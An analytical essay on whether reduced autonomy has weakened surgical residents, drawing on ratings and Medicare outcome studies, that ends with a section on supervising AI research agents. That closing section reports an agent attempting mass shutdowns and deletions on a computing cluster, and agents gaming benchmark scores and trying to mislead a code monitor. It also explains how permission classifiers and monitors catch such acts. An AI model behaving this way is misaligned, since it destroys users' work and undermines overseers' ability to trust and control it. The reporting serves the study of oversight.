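The four operations with figures in every column rank in the same order in each. The simplest explanation is that all three measures largely depend on how hard the operation is. Attendings step back when a resident removes an appendix because the operation is fairly easy, and residents feel able to do it for the same reason. The correlation would then be high even if independence had no effect on confidence.

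Jensen and colleagues' data can't rule this out, because each point in the correlation represents an operation, not a resident. The confidence survey, app ratings and logbook counts came from separate sources, so a resident's independence can't be compared with that resident's confidence. Suppose that among residents removing gallbladders, those who had often worked without help were no more confident than those who never had, and that the same was true of the other nine operations. The correlation would still be 0.84, because it uses only each operation's average.

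Ten data points are also very few, and some are unreliable. The figure for opening the chest after an injury comes from ten rated cases, and the resident was independent in one of them. The data also don't show that independence matters more than the number of cases. Jensen and colleagues argue that the quality of experience matters more, because confidence was not significantly correlated with case numbers (r = 0.61). But logbooks gave usable counts for only seven of the operations, and the interval for that correlation, −0.3 to 0.9, overlaps most of the interval for independence.

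In *Individual and Institutional Factors Associated with PGY5 General Surgery Resident Self-Efficacy*, Kearse, Schmiederer and colleagues (2022) used the same survey to compare residents with each other, which comes closer to the question. According to Jensen and colleagues' account of the study, residents were more confident if they had taken more responsibility in operations or taught juniors through them, or if their programs emphasised autonomy. But abler residents could have been both more confident and given more responsibility, and confident residents may remember having worked more independently than they did.

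Men were also more confident than women, as in several earlier surveys. Women may have had less autonomy, or men may have been more willing to choose "definitely", but neither explanation would show whether men or women were better surgeons.

### When residents rate themselves lower

Residents may be modest about their own readiness. In *SIMPL data, complex procedures*, Dann, Picart and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,694 app evaluations of fifth-year residents from 95 programs between 2015 and 2025. The operations were for weight loss or on the lower oesophagus and upper stomach. Attendings rated the resident practice-ready or better in 35.8% of evaluations, while residents gave themselves that rating in 20.6%. Attendings also reported giving meaningful autonomy more often than residents reported receiving it (46.2% against 38.5%).

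The gap was widest for fundoplication, in which the surgeon wraps the top of the stomach around the oesophagus to stop acid reflux. Attendings rated residents practice-ready in 47.4% of these operations, while residents rated themselves practice-ready in 19.4%. For an operation that cuts the muscle at the bottom of the oesophagus to help patients swallow, attendings gave that rating in 17.4% of cases and residents never did.

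If residents are equally modest in surveys, many of those who did not answer "definitely able" could probably do the operation. Attendings may instead be too generous to residents they have taught. Fellowship directors and older surgeons, who had less stake in the residency, were harsher, but they were giving general impressions rather than rating an operation they had just seen. The only way to tell who is right is to see what happens when residents operate without help.

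Low ratings in these operations are not in themselves a sign of failure. The EPAs do not cover these procedures, and hospitals often require a fellowship before they let a surgeon do weight-loss surgery. Dann and colleagues say they are not suggesting that every graduate should be ready for these operations.

The sample also has problems, because programs choose whether to use the app and half of the residents had two evaluations or fewer. Some programs may ask for more evaluations of residents who are struggling, while other residents may submit mainly the cases that went well. The app also recorded three quarters of the foregut operations as open surgery and none as robotic, which is implausible for a decade in which surgeons did most of them through small cuts. These problems probably affect the comparison between attendings and residents less than they affect the percentages themselves.

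### No ratings from the past

None of these surveys and ratings shows that graduates have become less capable, because nobody collected comparable ones from earlier generations. The surveys of residents' confidence begin in 2008, five years after the national limit on working hours, the app ratings in 2015, and the EPA ratings in 2023. The VA's record of residents' autonomy goes back to 2004, but there is no such record of their ability.

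The comparison with the past therefore rests on senior surgeons' memories. Mattar and colleagues wrote that nobody could deny graduating residents used to be superb, but had no ratings of them. Senior surgeons recall their own first year after decades of practice, and may credit their younger selves with skills they learned later. They also stayed in surgery, and colleagues who struggled and left are easier to forget.

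Experienced surgeons have watched many residents operate, so if several hundred of them independently notice a decline, that is some evidence of one. The evidence is weaker because they have all heard for years that training was getting worse. Residents have heard this too, which may lower their confidence regardless of their skill.

Researchers can't recover ratings from the 1990s, but they could look for a trend since 2015 in the ten years of evaluations that Dann and colleagues pooled. They could split the evaluations by year and keep only attendings who rated residents both early and late in the decade. This would show whether the same attendings' ratings of fifth-year residents had risen or fallen. Attendings' standards might still drift. To help account for this, surgeons could rate recordings of keyhole operations by residents from different decades without knowing which decade each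 came from, if enough hospitals have kept them.

### Whether autonomy leads to skill or follows it

In George's data, performance and autonomy rose together over the five years of training. That would happen if autonomy made residents better, but also if attendings gave more autonomy to residents who had improved for other reasons. The same attending also gave both ratings, as in the study by Williams and colleagues, so the link between performance and autonomy is probably overstated.

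Differences between programs also don't show whether autonomy improves competence or follows from it. Dann and colleagues estimated that the residency program accounted for 27% to 29% of the variation in whether attendings rated residents as competent, and about 32% of the variation in autonomy. Some programs may produce better surgeons by giving them more autonomy, but others may recruit stronger residents and trust them more, or may just have attendings who give high ratings for everything.

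Some attendings habitually give residents more autonomy than others do. If the rota decides which attendings a resident works with, some residents get months of extra autonomy by chance. Researchers could separate cause from effect without a new trial by comparing these residents with classmates who happened to work with stricter attendings, using only later ratings by attendings who had worked with neither group before. George's team had about 19 ratings per resident, which may be too few for rare operations but could be enough for gallbladder removals and hernia repairs. If the residents given more autonomy later performed no better, it would be hard to argue that a few extra months of it make much difference to skill.

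## How graduates' own patients fare

If surgical graduates have become less capable, their patients should be doing worse. Researchers can check this in Medicare records, which list who operated, how long the patient stayed in hospital and whether the patient died. In these records, the gap in deaths between new and experienced surgeons' patients has not widened so far, although new surgeons have become slower relative to experienced ones. Researchers cannot tell from the records whether graduates who had more autonomy as residents get better results than those who had less.

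### Comparing two gaps

Surgery has become safer for reasons unrelated to training, so later graduates' patients could die less often than earlier graduates' patients did, even if the later graduates were worse surgeons. Researchers can allow for this with difference-in-differences, in which they compare the patient death rates of new and experienced surgeons in each period and check whether the gap has changed.

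Later graduates may be performing worse than earlier ones even if fewer of their patients die, since improvements in hospital care can also reduce deaths. Suppose that deaths among new surgeons' patients fell from 7% to 6%, while better ward care cut deaths among experienced surgeons' patients from 6% to 4% over the same years. The new surgeons worked in the same hospitals, so deaths among their patients should also have fallen by two points, to 5%. Instead, the gap between the groups grew from one point to two, and the extra point counts against the later graduates.

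In *Duty Hour Reform and the Outcomes of Patients Treated by New Surgeons* (2020), Kelz, Niknam and colleagues used this method to study the 80-hour limit of 2003. They used the records of 1,483,074 Medicare patients who had general or orthopaedic operations in hospital in 1999–2003 or 2009–2013. The surgeons included 2,762 new surgeons trained before the limit, 2,119 new surgeons trained after it, and 15,041 surgeons with at least ten years in practice. New surgeons were those in their first three years of independent practice.

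Kelz and colleagues randomly picked ten patients of each new surgeon, so that the busiest surgeons would not dominate the results. They paired each new surgeon with an experienced one at the same hospital, and matched the ten patients with ten of the experienced surgeon's patients who had the same operations and were similar in age, illness and urgency. The matched comparison uses 87,960 patients, far fewer than the headline figure.

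| Outcome | 1999–2003, new v experienced | 2009–2013, new v experienced | Change in the gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 7.0% v 6.3% | 6.2% v 5.9% | Odds ratio 0.93 (0.83–1.05) |
| Death after a complication | 10.8% v 10.0% | 9.5% v 9.3% | Odds ratio 0.92 (0.80–1.06) |
| Readmission or death | 19.8% v 18.1% | 19.4% v 18.6% | Odds ratio 0.94 (0.88–1.01) |
| Prolonged stay | 63.7% v 62.8% | 56.9% v 54.5% | Odds ratio 1.08 (1.02–1.15) |
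| Anaesthesia time | 151 v 141 minutes | 155 v 138 minutes | 9 minutes longer (7.5–10.5) |
| Cost of care over 30 days | $20,713 v $19,751 | $22,404 v $20,998 | $255 more (2–508) |

In the earlier period, new surgeons' patients had 13% higher odds of dying than experienced surgeons' patients (odds ratio 1.13, interval 1.05 to 1.22). In the later period the odds were 6% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (1.06, interval 0.97 to 1.16). The ratio of the later odds ratio to the earlier one was 0.93, so the gap shrank slightly if it changed at all.

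The new surgeons of 1999–2003, who trained with no national limit on their hours, are the ones whose patients clearly died more often than experienced surgeons' patients. Mattar and colleagues wrote that graduating residents used to be superb, but some of what senior surgeons now see as a decline in training may be the ordinary inexperience of any new surgeon.

Deaths after a complication depend partly on how well surgeons recover from errors, and Kelz and colleagues found no sign that the later graduates were worse at this. But nurses and intensive-care doctors also do much of the work of rescuing a patient, so a surgeon's weakness might not show up in the death rate at a good hospital.

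### General surgeons and orthopaedic surgeons

In general surgery, the subject of most of the worry about autonomy, the gap in death rates between new and experienced surgeons' patients almost disappeared. In the earlier period, 7.4% of new surgeons' patients died, compared with 6.4% of experienced surgeons' patients. In the later period, the rates were 6.9% and 6.8% (odds ratio for the change 0.86, interval 0.74 to 1.00). Nearly half of the narrowing came from a rise in deaths among experienced surgeons' patients, and the rest from a fall among new surgeons' patients. In orthopaedics, the gap barely changed (odds ratio 1.04, interval 0.87 to 1.24).

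The clearest sign of a decline is the nine extra minutes of anaesthesia for new surgeons' patients, relative to experienced surgeons' patients. The gap widened by the same amount in both specialties. In orthopaedics, this was mostly because experienced surgeons got about eight minutes faster, while new ones slowed by two. In general surgery, experienced surgeons' times hardly changed and new surgeons' times rose from 156 minutes to 165. Surgeons who did less of the operating as residents might well be slower when they first work alone, but new surgeons might also be more careful or do more of their operations by slower keyhole methods.

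The longer stays are harder to interpret. A stay counted as prolonged if it went past the point at which the rate of discharge for that operation starts to fall. Prolonged stays became less common for both groups, but the drop was larger for experienced surgeons' patients. Kelz and colleagues suggest that new surgeons may keep patients in longer to avoid readmissions, because residency now puts more emphasis on how care works across the hospital. The extra cost was about 1% of the total.

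The result on deaths is reassuring but not precise enough to settle whether close supervision does more good than harm. At the upper end of the interval, later graduates would have had about three more deaths per 1,000 operations than expected. By Kashner and colleagues' estimate, a resident's 150 autonomous operations would lead to about 0.3 additional deaths. Autonomy would make up for those deaths if it lowered the graduate's death rate by 0.5 per 1,000 over their first 600 operations. Kelz and colleagues could have missed an increase six times that large among later graduates.

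### What else changed between the two periods

The study compares two eras of training that differed in more than autonomy. The later graduates had shorter hours, probably had less autonomy, and had learned more keyhole surgery, so a higher death rate among their patients could not have been attributed to any one of these changes. Their patients did not die more often. Less autonomy may have done no harm, or better teaching may have made up for it.

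The later period also came before autonomy reached its lowest recorded levels, at the VA in 2014–2019. Residents who trained in those years started practice around 2019, six years after the study's last operations.

Difference-in-differences also assumes that experienced surgeons are a stable comparison group. If surgeons in their fifties were slow to take up new techniques that recent graduates had learned in residency, the gap would narrow even if residency had become worse at teaching judgment. The rise in deaths among experienced general surgeons' patients is some evidence of such a problem, though it may only mean that those patients were sicker.

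Fellowships may also have hidden a decline. Kelz and colleagues chose not to separate surgeons who had taken one from those who went straight into practice. If more of the later graduates took fellowships, more of them had an extra year or two of supervised surgery before operating independently. That training also benefits patients, so the results can't be credited to residency alone.

The study also included only about a quarter of the roughly 20,000 new general and orthopaedic surgeons in the two periods. It excluded, among others, surgeons who did fewer than ten eligible operations on Medicare patients at a single hospital. It would therefore miss new surgeons who avoided operating, or whose hospitals had doubts about them and gave them few patients. Kelz and colleagues also dropped 14% of the later new surgeons for lack of a good match, twice the share they dropped from the earlier group.

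### Which patients new surgeons get

New surgeons get patients who are more likely to die, although a hospital that doubted its new surgeons could give them the easier cases. *A National Comparison of Operative Outcomes of New and Experienced Surgeons* (2021), a follow-up by the same team, looked more closely at 2009–2013. Emergency admissions made up 53.9% of new surgeons' patients, compared with 25.8% of experienced surgeons' patients at the same hospitals. New surgeons' patients were also older, with 25.8% aged 85 or over, compared with 16.3% of experienced surgeons' patients.

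The team matched the patients in stages to see how much of the difference in deaths these patterns explained:

| Patients matched by | Deaths, new v experienced | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Year of operation | 6.2% v 4.5% | 1.42 (1.33–1.52) |
| Also type of operation | 6.2% v 5.1% | 1.24 (1.16–1.32) |
| Also emergency admission | 6.2% v 5.6% | 1.12 (1.05–1.19) |
| Also age, illnesses and other risks | 6.2% v 5.9% | 1.06 (0.97–1.16) |

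The last row is the same as the later result in the original study because the follow-up used the same 1,820 pairs of surgeons, so it is not further evidence that new surgeons do well. But the follow-up does explain why they can look so bad. When a senior surgeon notices that a new partner's patients die more often, the main reason is probably that the new partner is on call for more emergencies.

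Hospitals seem to keep some of the hardest planned operations away from new surgeons. Before matching, operations to remove part of the pancreas made up 0.7% of new general surgeons' cases in the later period and 2.5% of experienced surgeons' cases. Because of the matching by operation, the results provide little evidence about how new surgeons would do at operations they rarely perform.

Hospitals can also protect patients by having senior colleagues help new surgeons. Many older surgeons in Napolitano and colleagues' survey said that new partners often called them in. Medicare's records attribute the outcome to the new surgeon even when a colleague joined the operation. In its brief on the follow-up, Penn LDI (2019), a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended that new surgeons discuss high-risk cases with an experienced colleague, which many presumably already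 do.

Help of this kind improves the results of every generation of new surgeons, so it could hide a decline only if later graduates got more of it than earlier ones did. They may have, though nobody has measured it. More help would be consistent with the longer operations, since waiting for a colleague takes time.

### Colons and gallbladders

*Evaluating Educational Outcomes Using Patient Outcomes of New Surgeons Performing Partial Colectomy* (George, Thelen and colleagues, 2023) gets closer to the effect of gaps in training by comparing gallbladder removal, which residents learn thoroughly, with removal of part of the colon, for which training is limited. The study used Medicare records from 2007 to 2018, covering about 696,000 operations by 14,449 surgeons, and compared results by how long the surgeon had been in practice.

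| Within 30 days | Surgeon's 1st year | Surgeon's 15th year |
|---|---|---|
| Colon: serious complications | 5.22% | 4.37% |
| Colon: deaths | 3.05% | 2.83% |
| Gallbladder: serious complications | 4.11% | 3.89% |
| Gallbladder: deaths | 1.71% | 1.70% |

New surgeons did significantly worse than experienced ones at colon operations but not at gallbladder removals. This fits the ratings of residents, who are far more often rated ready to remove a gallbladder alone than part of a colon, and far more often get the chance to. If residency did not affect how later patients fare, one might expect new surgeons to be at the same disadvantage in both operations.

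Operating on the colon is also harder, though, and surgeons may take longer to master a hard operation however they trained. Weininger and colleagues found a similar contrast between heart surgeons' valve and bypass operations. Surgeons in their fifteenth year had trained before the 80-hour limit or just as it took effect, while those in their first year had trained mostly under it, so the difference between them may reflect both inexperience and changes in residency. Surgeons with poor results may also have stopped doing colon operations before their fifteenth year.

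George and colleagues conclude that more attention to colon operations during residency may benefit patients. This is reasonable, but their results can't show whether residents need more colon operations, more autonomy in them, or both. Researchers could learn more by following graduates of programs where residents often lead colon operations. If those graduates' early results were as poor as other graduates', the difficulty of the operation would be the better explanation.

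### Ratings in training and complications afterwards

If programs could tell which residents will have poor results, they could give those residents more training before graduation. Since 2013, the ACGME has required every program to report Milestones twice a year. These rate each resident's competence in areas such as patient care, medical knowledge and professionalism. Three groups of researchers have compared surgeons' Milestones with how their patients fared after the surgeons graduated, and they reached different conclusions.

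Kendrick and colleagues (2023) studied 701 general surgeons who had gone into practice without a fellowship. They compared the surgeons' ratings from the last year of residency with the results of 12,400 higher-risk operations on Medicare patients in the first two years of practice. Complications followed 23% of operations by surgeons whose programs had rated them proficient and 22% of operations by the others. In both groups, severe complications followed 9% of operations and death followed 5%. Ratings of technical skill alone did not predict outcomes either.

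Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings and Surgeons’ Early Outcomes*, found an association between ratings and outcomes, but only among graduates of some programs. They studied 327 vascular surgeons who performed 4,213 repairs of swollen aortas by threading a lining inside the artery. Major complications followed 9.5% of these repairs. Smith and colleagues averaged each surgeon's ratings on the 15 Milestones that experts had picked beforehand as most relevant to the operation. A score of 4 out of 5 means ready for unsupervised practice.

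Some programs rate everyone generously, so Smith and colleagues looked at how far each resident's score was above or below the program's average. The table gives the odds of a major complication for a surgeon who scored one point higher than a fellow graduate of the same program:

| Program's average score | Odds ratio per extra point | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 0.50 | 0.26–0.95 |
| 3.75 | 0.68 | 0.44–1.03 |
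| 4.00 | 0.92 | 0.65–1.29 |
| 4.25 | 1.24 | 0.77–2.00 |

In a program with an average rating of 3.5, a rating one point higher was associated with half the odds of a major complication. But one point is about three times the typical spread around a program's average, and a more ordinary difference of a third of a point would correspond to about 20% lower odds. In the three quarters of programs that averaged 3.77 or more, the association was weaker and could be due to chance. In programs that averaged above about 4.1, the model predicts more complications for higher-rated graduates.

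Smith and colleagues, some of them ACGME researchers, suggest that low-scoring programs may have resisted grade inflation and used the whole scale, which would make their ratings more informative. This is plausible, but the evidence that the association differs between programs is weak for major complications (interval 1.03 to 10.92, where 1 means no difference) and stronger for minor ones. Half of the surgeons had performed eight or fewer of these repairs, too few to show much about any one surgeon.

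*The Predictive Performance of General Surgery Milestones on Post-Graduation Outcomes* (*Annals of Surgery*, 2024) covers 278 general surgeons in Florida, New York and Pennsylvania. The researchers gave a machine-learning model 120 measures drawn from each surgeon's Milestones ratings in the last two years of residency. The most predictive measures dated from 12 to 18 months before graduation and concerned skill during operations, ethical principles, and guiding patients safely through their care. On one of the patient-care ratings, surgeons whose patients had high rates of death or serious complications had averaged 2.86, and the others 3.04.

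That gap is small. The researchers had 120 measures to search and only 278 surgeons, so a few measures would look predictive by chance. Someone should test the same ratings on a new group of graduates before any program relies on them.

### Why the three studies disagree

Differences in when residents were rated may explain part of the disagreement. In the three-state study, ratings were well spread out in the middle of the fourth year, but the final ratings differed little between residents. Programs have an obvious reason to report that residents about to graduate are ready. Kendrick and colleagues used ratings from the last year, which may have varied too little to show a link with patient outcomes.

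The studies also differ in what they tried to predict. Smith and colleagues matched specific ratings to a single kind of operation and took complications from a registry that the surgeons' hospitals keep to record them. Kendrick and colleagues combined 23 kinds of operation and relied on bills, which can miss complications or record them inaccurately. They also compared residents across programs, some of which may have rated residents much more generously than others.

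Finally, Milestones may predict very little, and the two positive studies may have found chance patterns. Kendrick's study deserves the most weight because it had the most surgeons and addressed the simplest question. A much larger study of hospital doctors also supports this explanation. Landon and colleagues found that patients of doctors with higher certification exam scores had better outcomes, but found no link between patients' outcomes and Milestones, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

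*Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, however, reports that primary care doctors with higher milestone ratings for professionalism and communication got better reviews from patients in their first year of practice. Supervisors can evidently recognise a resident who treats people well, but they may find it harder to judge how a resident will operate alone, particularly if they have rarely seen the resident do so.

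Smith and colleagues cite a study by Birkmeyer and colleagues that linked practising surgeons' technical skill to their complication rates. The most likely reason for Kendrick's result is therefore that the ratings measured skill poorly, rather than that skill made no difference to patients. This is also a reason to be cautious about the "practice-ready" ratings that attendings give after operations, which nobody has yet checked against graduates' later results.

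Even a rating that predicted complications perfectly would show only that weak residents become weak surgeons, not that more autonomy would have helped them.

### Ranking programs by their graduates

Where a surgeon trained seems to make a small difference to how their patients fare. *Using patient outcomes to assess surgical residency program performance* (Mathias, 2015) summarises a study that ranked general surgery programs by how their graduates' patients fared, including deaths in hospital, complications, long stays and deaths after a complication. Patients of surgeons from the top third of programs had slightly but significantly fewer of these problems than patients of surgeons from the bottom third.

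Rankings like this can exaggerate the differences between programs. Suppose the graduates of 30 identical programs operate on 1,000 patients per program, with a true complication rate of 10%. By luck alone, the top third of programs would average about 9% and the bottom third about 11%. To avoid this, researchers have to rank programs on one set of patients and compare them on another. Programs also differ in the residents they recruit and in the hospitals where their graduates later work, which mattered a great deal for the obstetricians Epstein and colleagues studied.

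The type of program doesn't seem to matter much. In the same three states, patients of surgeons from university programs and from other programs had similar rates of death, complications and long hospital stays once researchers matched the patients, operations and hospitals. But those surgeons had been in practice for more than 16 years on average, long enough for most differences in training to have worn off.

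### Autonomy itself

No published study, including any from 2025 or 2026, appears to link surgeons' autonomy as residents to the outcomes of patients they treated after graduating. *Early career surgeon performance*, a proposal for a US government research grant, calls the harm to patients from gaps in surgical training "unknown". Its listed aims include testing whether ratings of trainees predict their later patients' outcomes, but not measuring the effect of autonomy.

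The data for such a study already exist. Researchers could use app ratings like those Dann and colleagues analysed to divide programs into high- and low-autonomy groups, then compare outcomes for the patients their graduates treat in the first three years of practice. High-autonomy programs may attract stronger residents, so a better study would look at changes over time. If autonomy matters, graduates of the programs where it fell most should show the largest decline in patient outcomes relative to experienced surgeons at the same hospitals.

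Such a study could miss a modest effect. The later group of new surgeons in Kelz and colleagues' data performed 68,036 operations in four years. If these were split evenly between the two groups being compared and the complication rate was 10%, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 percentage points, after allowing for similarities among each surgeon's patients. That is almost as large as the gap in colon operations between surgeons in their first year and those in their fifteenth. Twelve years of records would reduce the detectable difference to about 0.4 points, still more than the earlier break-even gain of 0.25 points over 600 operations.

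## What supervision of AI researchers costs and what it prevents

AI researchers, meaning AI systems that carry out research tasks, can work through the night and try hundreds of ideas, so the people supervising them are often the slowest part of a project. Much of the burden of close supervision is therefore immediate, because agents sit idle while supervisors spend their days reading the agents' work. In 2026, several groups measured parts of this burden and some of the problems supervisors catch.

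### Four ways to supervise

Suppose an AI is looking for a training method that makes a chatbot less likely to lie. People can supervise the AI's research in four main ways, and most projects combine them.

| Form of supervision | What happens | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | A person says yes or no before the agent runs a command or changes a file | Dangerous commands that the person approves out of habit |
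| Reviewing finished work | A person reads the code, results and write-up at the end | Damage during the run, and flaws the reader doesn't notice |
| Checking samples | A person reads a random share of the runs in full | Nearly everything outside the sample |
| Checking by machine | A program tests the result, or another model reads the commands or code | Whatever the program doesn't test |

Approving each step is the closest equivalent to a scrubbed attending who leads the resident through an operation.

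### Approving each step

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked most users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test of how often people reject dangerous commands when asked for permission. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%). An automated classifier, which blocks commands that look destructive or irreversible, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rejection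 rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Having a person review commands alongside the classifier would have helped very little, because the testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed. The classifier stopped 800 that a tester had approved.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so people working on a real project might check more carefully. Evidence from real use is consistent with the test but weaker, because users chose between manual approval and the classifier themselves, and a model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier.

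Users approve 97% of these permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the contrast suggests that people supervise better when they make a few large decisions than when they make hundreds of small ones.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a person who costs $150 an hour spends ten seconds on each prompt, at about 42 cents each, and that one command in 10,000 is dangerous. If that person catches dangerous commands at the same rate as the testers, the prompts pay for themselves only if a dangerous command would do more than about $31,000 of damage. If the classifier is already running, the person catches so few more dangerous commands that the damage would have to exceed about $730,000.

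In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. A classifier stopped it, but Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The larger drawback of step-by-step approval is probably the delay, because the agent stops until somebody answers. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted the automated check ship about 25% more code changes. But these users chose to adopt it and may already have been more productive, which is the same selection problem that affects comparisons of residents.

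### How users hand over control

Many users had stopped approving each step before Anthropic changed the default. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026. In the study, new users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on the study, reports that the share was over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions.

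The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving every action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looked wrong. But people who stayed for 750 sessions may have been more trusting, or better at spotting problems, from the start.

Anthropic concluded that users give models less freedom than the models can handle, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces part of Anthropic's study. The models' longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. By comparison, the research group METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

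This comparison is weak evidence that users are too cautious. As Anthropic acknowledges, the five hours are how long a person would need, and a model may finish the same task much faster. METR's estimate is also for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time, and a user whose agent fails half its tasks has good reason to check on it.

### Two days without a human researcher

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI researchers can manage without close human supervision. In the study, agents tried to reduce ten faults in small, openly available models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

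Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. It then posted the score to a forum the other agents could read, and started again.

Machines checked these steps closely, but no person approved them. One monitor, itself a Claude model, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts such as training on test data. Another checked that the paper described the code accurately. A separate program then scored the trained model on questions the agents never saw, and disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

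Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

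The comparison was uneven, because the researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not improve them. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the best favours lucky attempts. A person with two days and the same equipment might have done much better. Chen and colleagues see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests and agents searching for methods that pass them.

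In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tested human guidance more directly. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets of runs scored about the same. The steering was light, since the agents could drop the researcher's idea after giving it a fair try.

Human supervision would also have cost far more than the agents did. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the processors. At those rates, five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, while having a researcher review 150 methods for half an hour each would take 75 hours and cost $11,250.

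In an earlier project with a similar result, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. After 800 combined hours of work, the agents had closed 97% of the performance gap between a model trained on the weaker model's answers and one trained on correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including training.

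These agents worked on small models or narrow problems. In an early test on a larger model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 by changing only its training data. In about 60 hours, the agent produced a version that scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit measured only those ten faults, so the score doesn't reflect any others that the agent may have missed or introduced.

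### Checking the result instead of the work

Mathematics allows agents even more independence. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof.

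If all the agents ran the whole time, they worked a combined 880,000 hours. A supervisor who spent one minute on each of those hours would need about seven working years.

A proof checker makes that unnecessary. The theorem and its proof have to be written in a formal language, and the checker accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. The rules are the same whether the proof came from a great mathematician or from an agent that had spent three days on faulty work. People still have to read the theorem, because a correct proof of the wrong statement would also pass. In this case, they need to notice that the theorem allows an outside force.

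The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but a proof checker can't settle who deserves the credit or how much the agents found without help.

Most research has no check this reliable, and an unreliable one does more damage when agents make many attempts. Suppose 10,000 attempts include ten right answers. A proof checker accepts only those ten. A check that passes 1% of bad work would accept about 100 wrong answers along with the ten right ones, so only about one in eleven accepted results would be right. Running more agents would produce more right answers but wouldn't improve that proportion.

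Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 agent runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, since benchmark scores are partly random. One such method ranked among the top three methods for its fault. Ten runs involved training data that imitated the tests, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor (some runs did more than one of these). None of the methods from those two groups reached the top three.

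A monitor scanned every run to find these cases. A person who read a random tenth of the runs and recognised every cheat would have found about four of the 39, with a 98% chance of finding at least one. Checking samples can therefore show that agents are cheating without much reading, but it is a poor way to keep every bad result out.

### Where people still steer

People still took part in most AI development at Google DeepMind in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and said that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. The news site Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

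The 88% figure is weaker evidence for supervision than it appears, because it measures how often people took part, which can differ from how often the work would have failed without them. If a lab's engineers steered out of habit, the figure would be high no matter how good the models were. Similarly, a VA record that an attending scrubbed in doesn't show that the resident needed one.

AI is also contributing more to this work, so each hour spent waiting for a person holds up more of it. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

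Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

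Models do worse on research work that has no automatic score. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the results by the standards it sets for its staff. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

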